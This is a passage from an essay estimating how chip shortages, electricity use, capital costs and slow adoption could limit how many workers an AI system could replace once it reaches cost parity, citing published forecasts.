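This could greatly reduce the number of people whose work the system could do when it reached parity. Suppose the world has $500 billion of computation to spare for it in 2028, about five times what the leading AI companies now earn in a year. If a year of one person's work costs $5 million, 100 times a $50,000 salary, the system can do the work of 100,000 people. If the computation it needs falls fivefold each year, it reaches parity after 2.9 years. By then, it could do the work of about 230 million people if the available computation grows threefold a year, or about 32 million if it grows 1.5-fold. With the slower growth, another two years at the same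 rates would raise the number to 1.8 billion.

So a chip shortage on this scale would delay wide use by a year or so, as long as software kept getting more efficient. The delay may be longer, because researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and slower growth in computation would probably slow those efficiency gains as well. Scarce chips would also cost more, which would delay parity itself.

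Electricity is a smaller part of the price but could still limit supply. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures, an H100 and its cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts. A system that needs 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second for each person it replaces would use 25 of these chips and 35 kilowatts of electricity, costing about $2.50 an hour. Doing the work of 100 million full-time employees would take about 7,000 terawatt-hours a year, nearly a quarter of the electricity the world generates. Newer chips and better software would reduce this. But if matching each worker's brain took 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, replacing the same workforce would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

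80,000 Hours estimates that if AI chips keep selling at the current rate, they will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would bring that to 40% and require a huge number of new power plants. AI companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price for power, but they would still have to wait for permits and construction.

Raising capital may be the hardest limit for a very expensive system. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on computers that could train a model with 100 times as much computation as GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. Investors might pay for that if AI were already earning trillions, but a system that costs more than the people it replaces would have few customers outside research, defense and emergencies, so investors would have to expect its price to fall. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders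 gave only a 46% chance that the supply of chips and power would grow enough, partly because such large investments are hard to justify when the return is uncertain.

Even with enough chips, adoption can be slow. Barak notes that a self-driving car won a race through city streets in 2007 and another passed a driving test in 2012, yet such cars were still rare ten years later. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* predicts that superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has fully spread through the economy. In that case, the first AGI might never be widely used, because employers who had waited for its price to fall would buy its successor instead.
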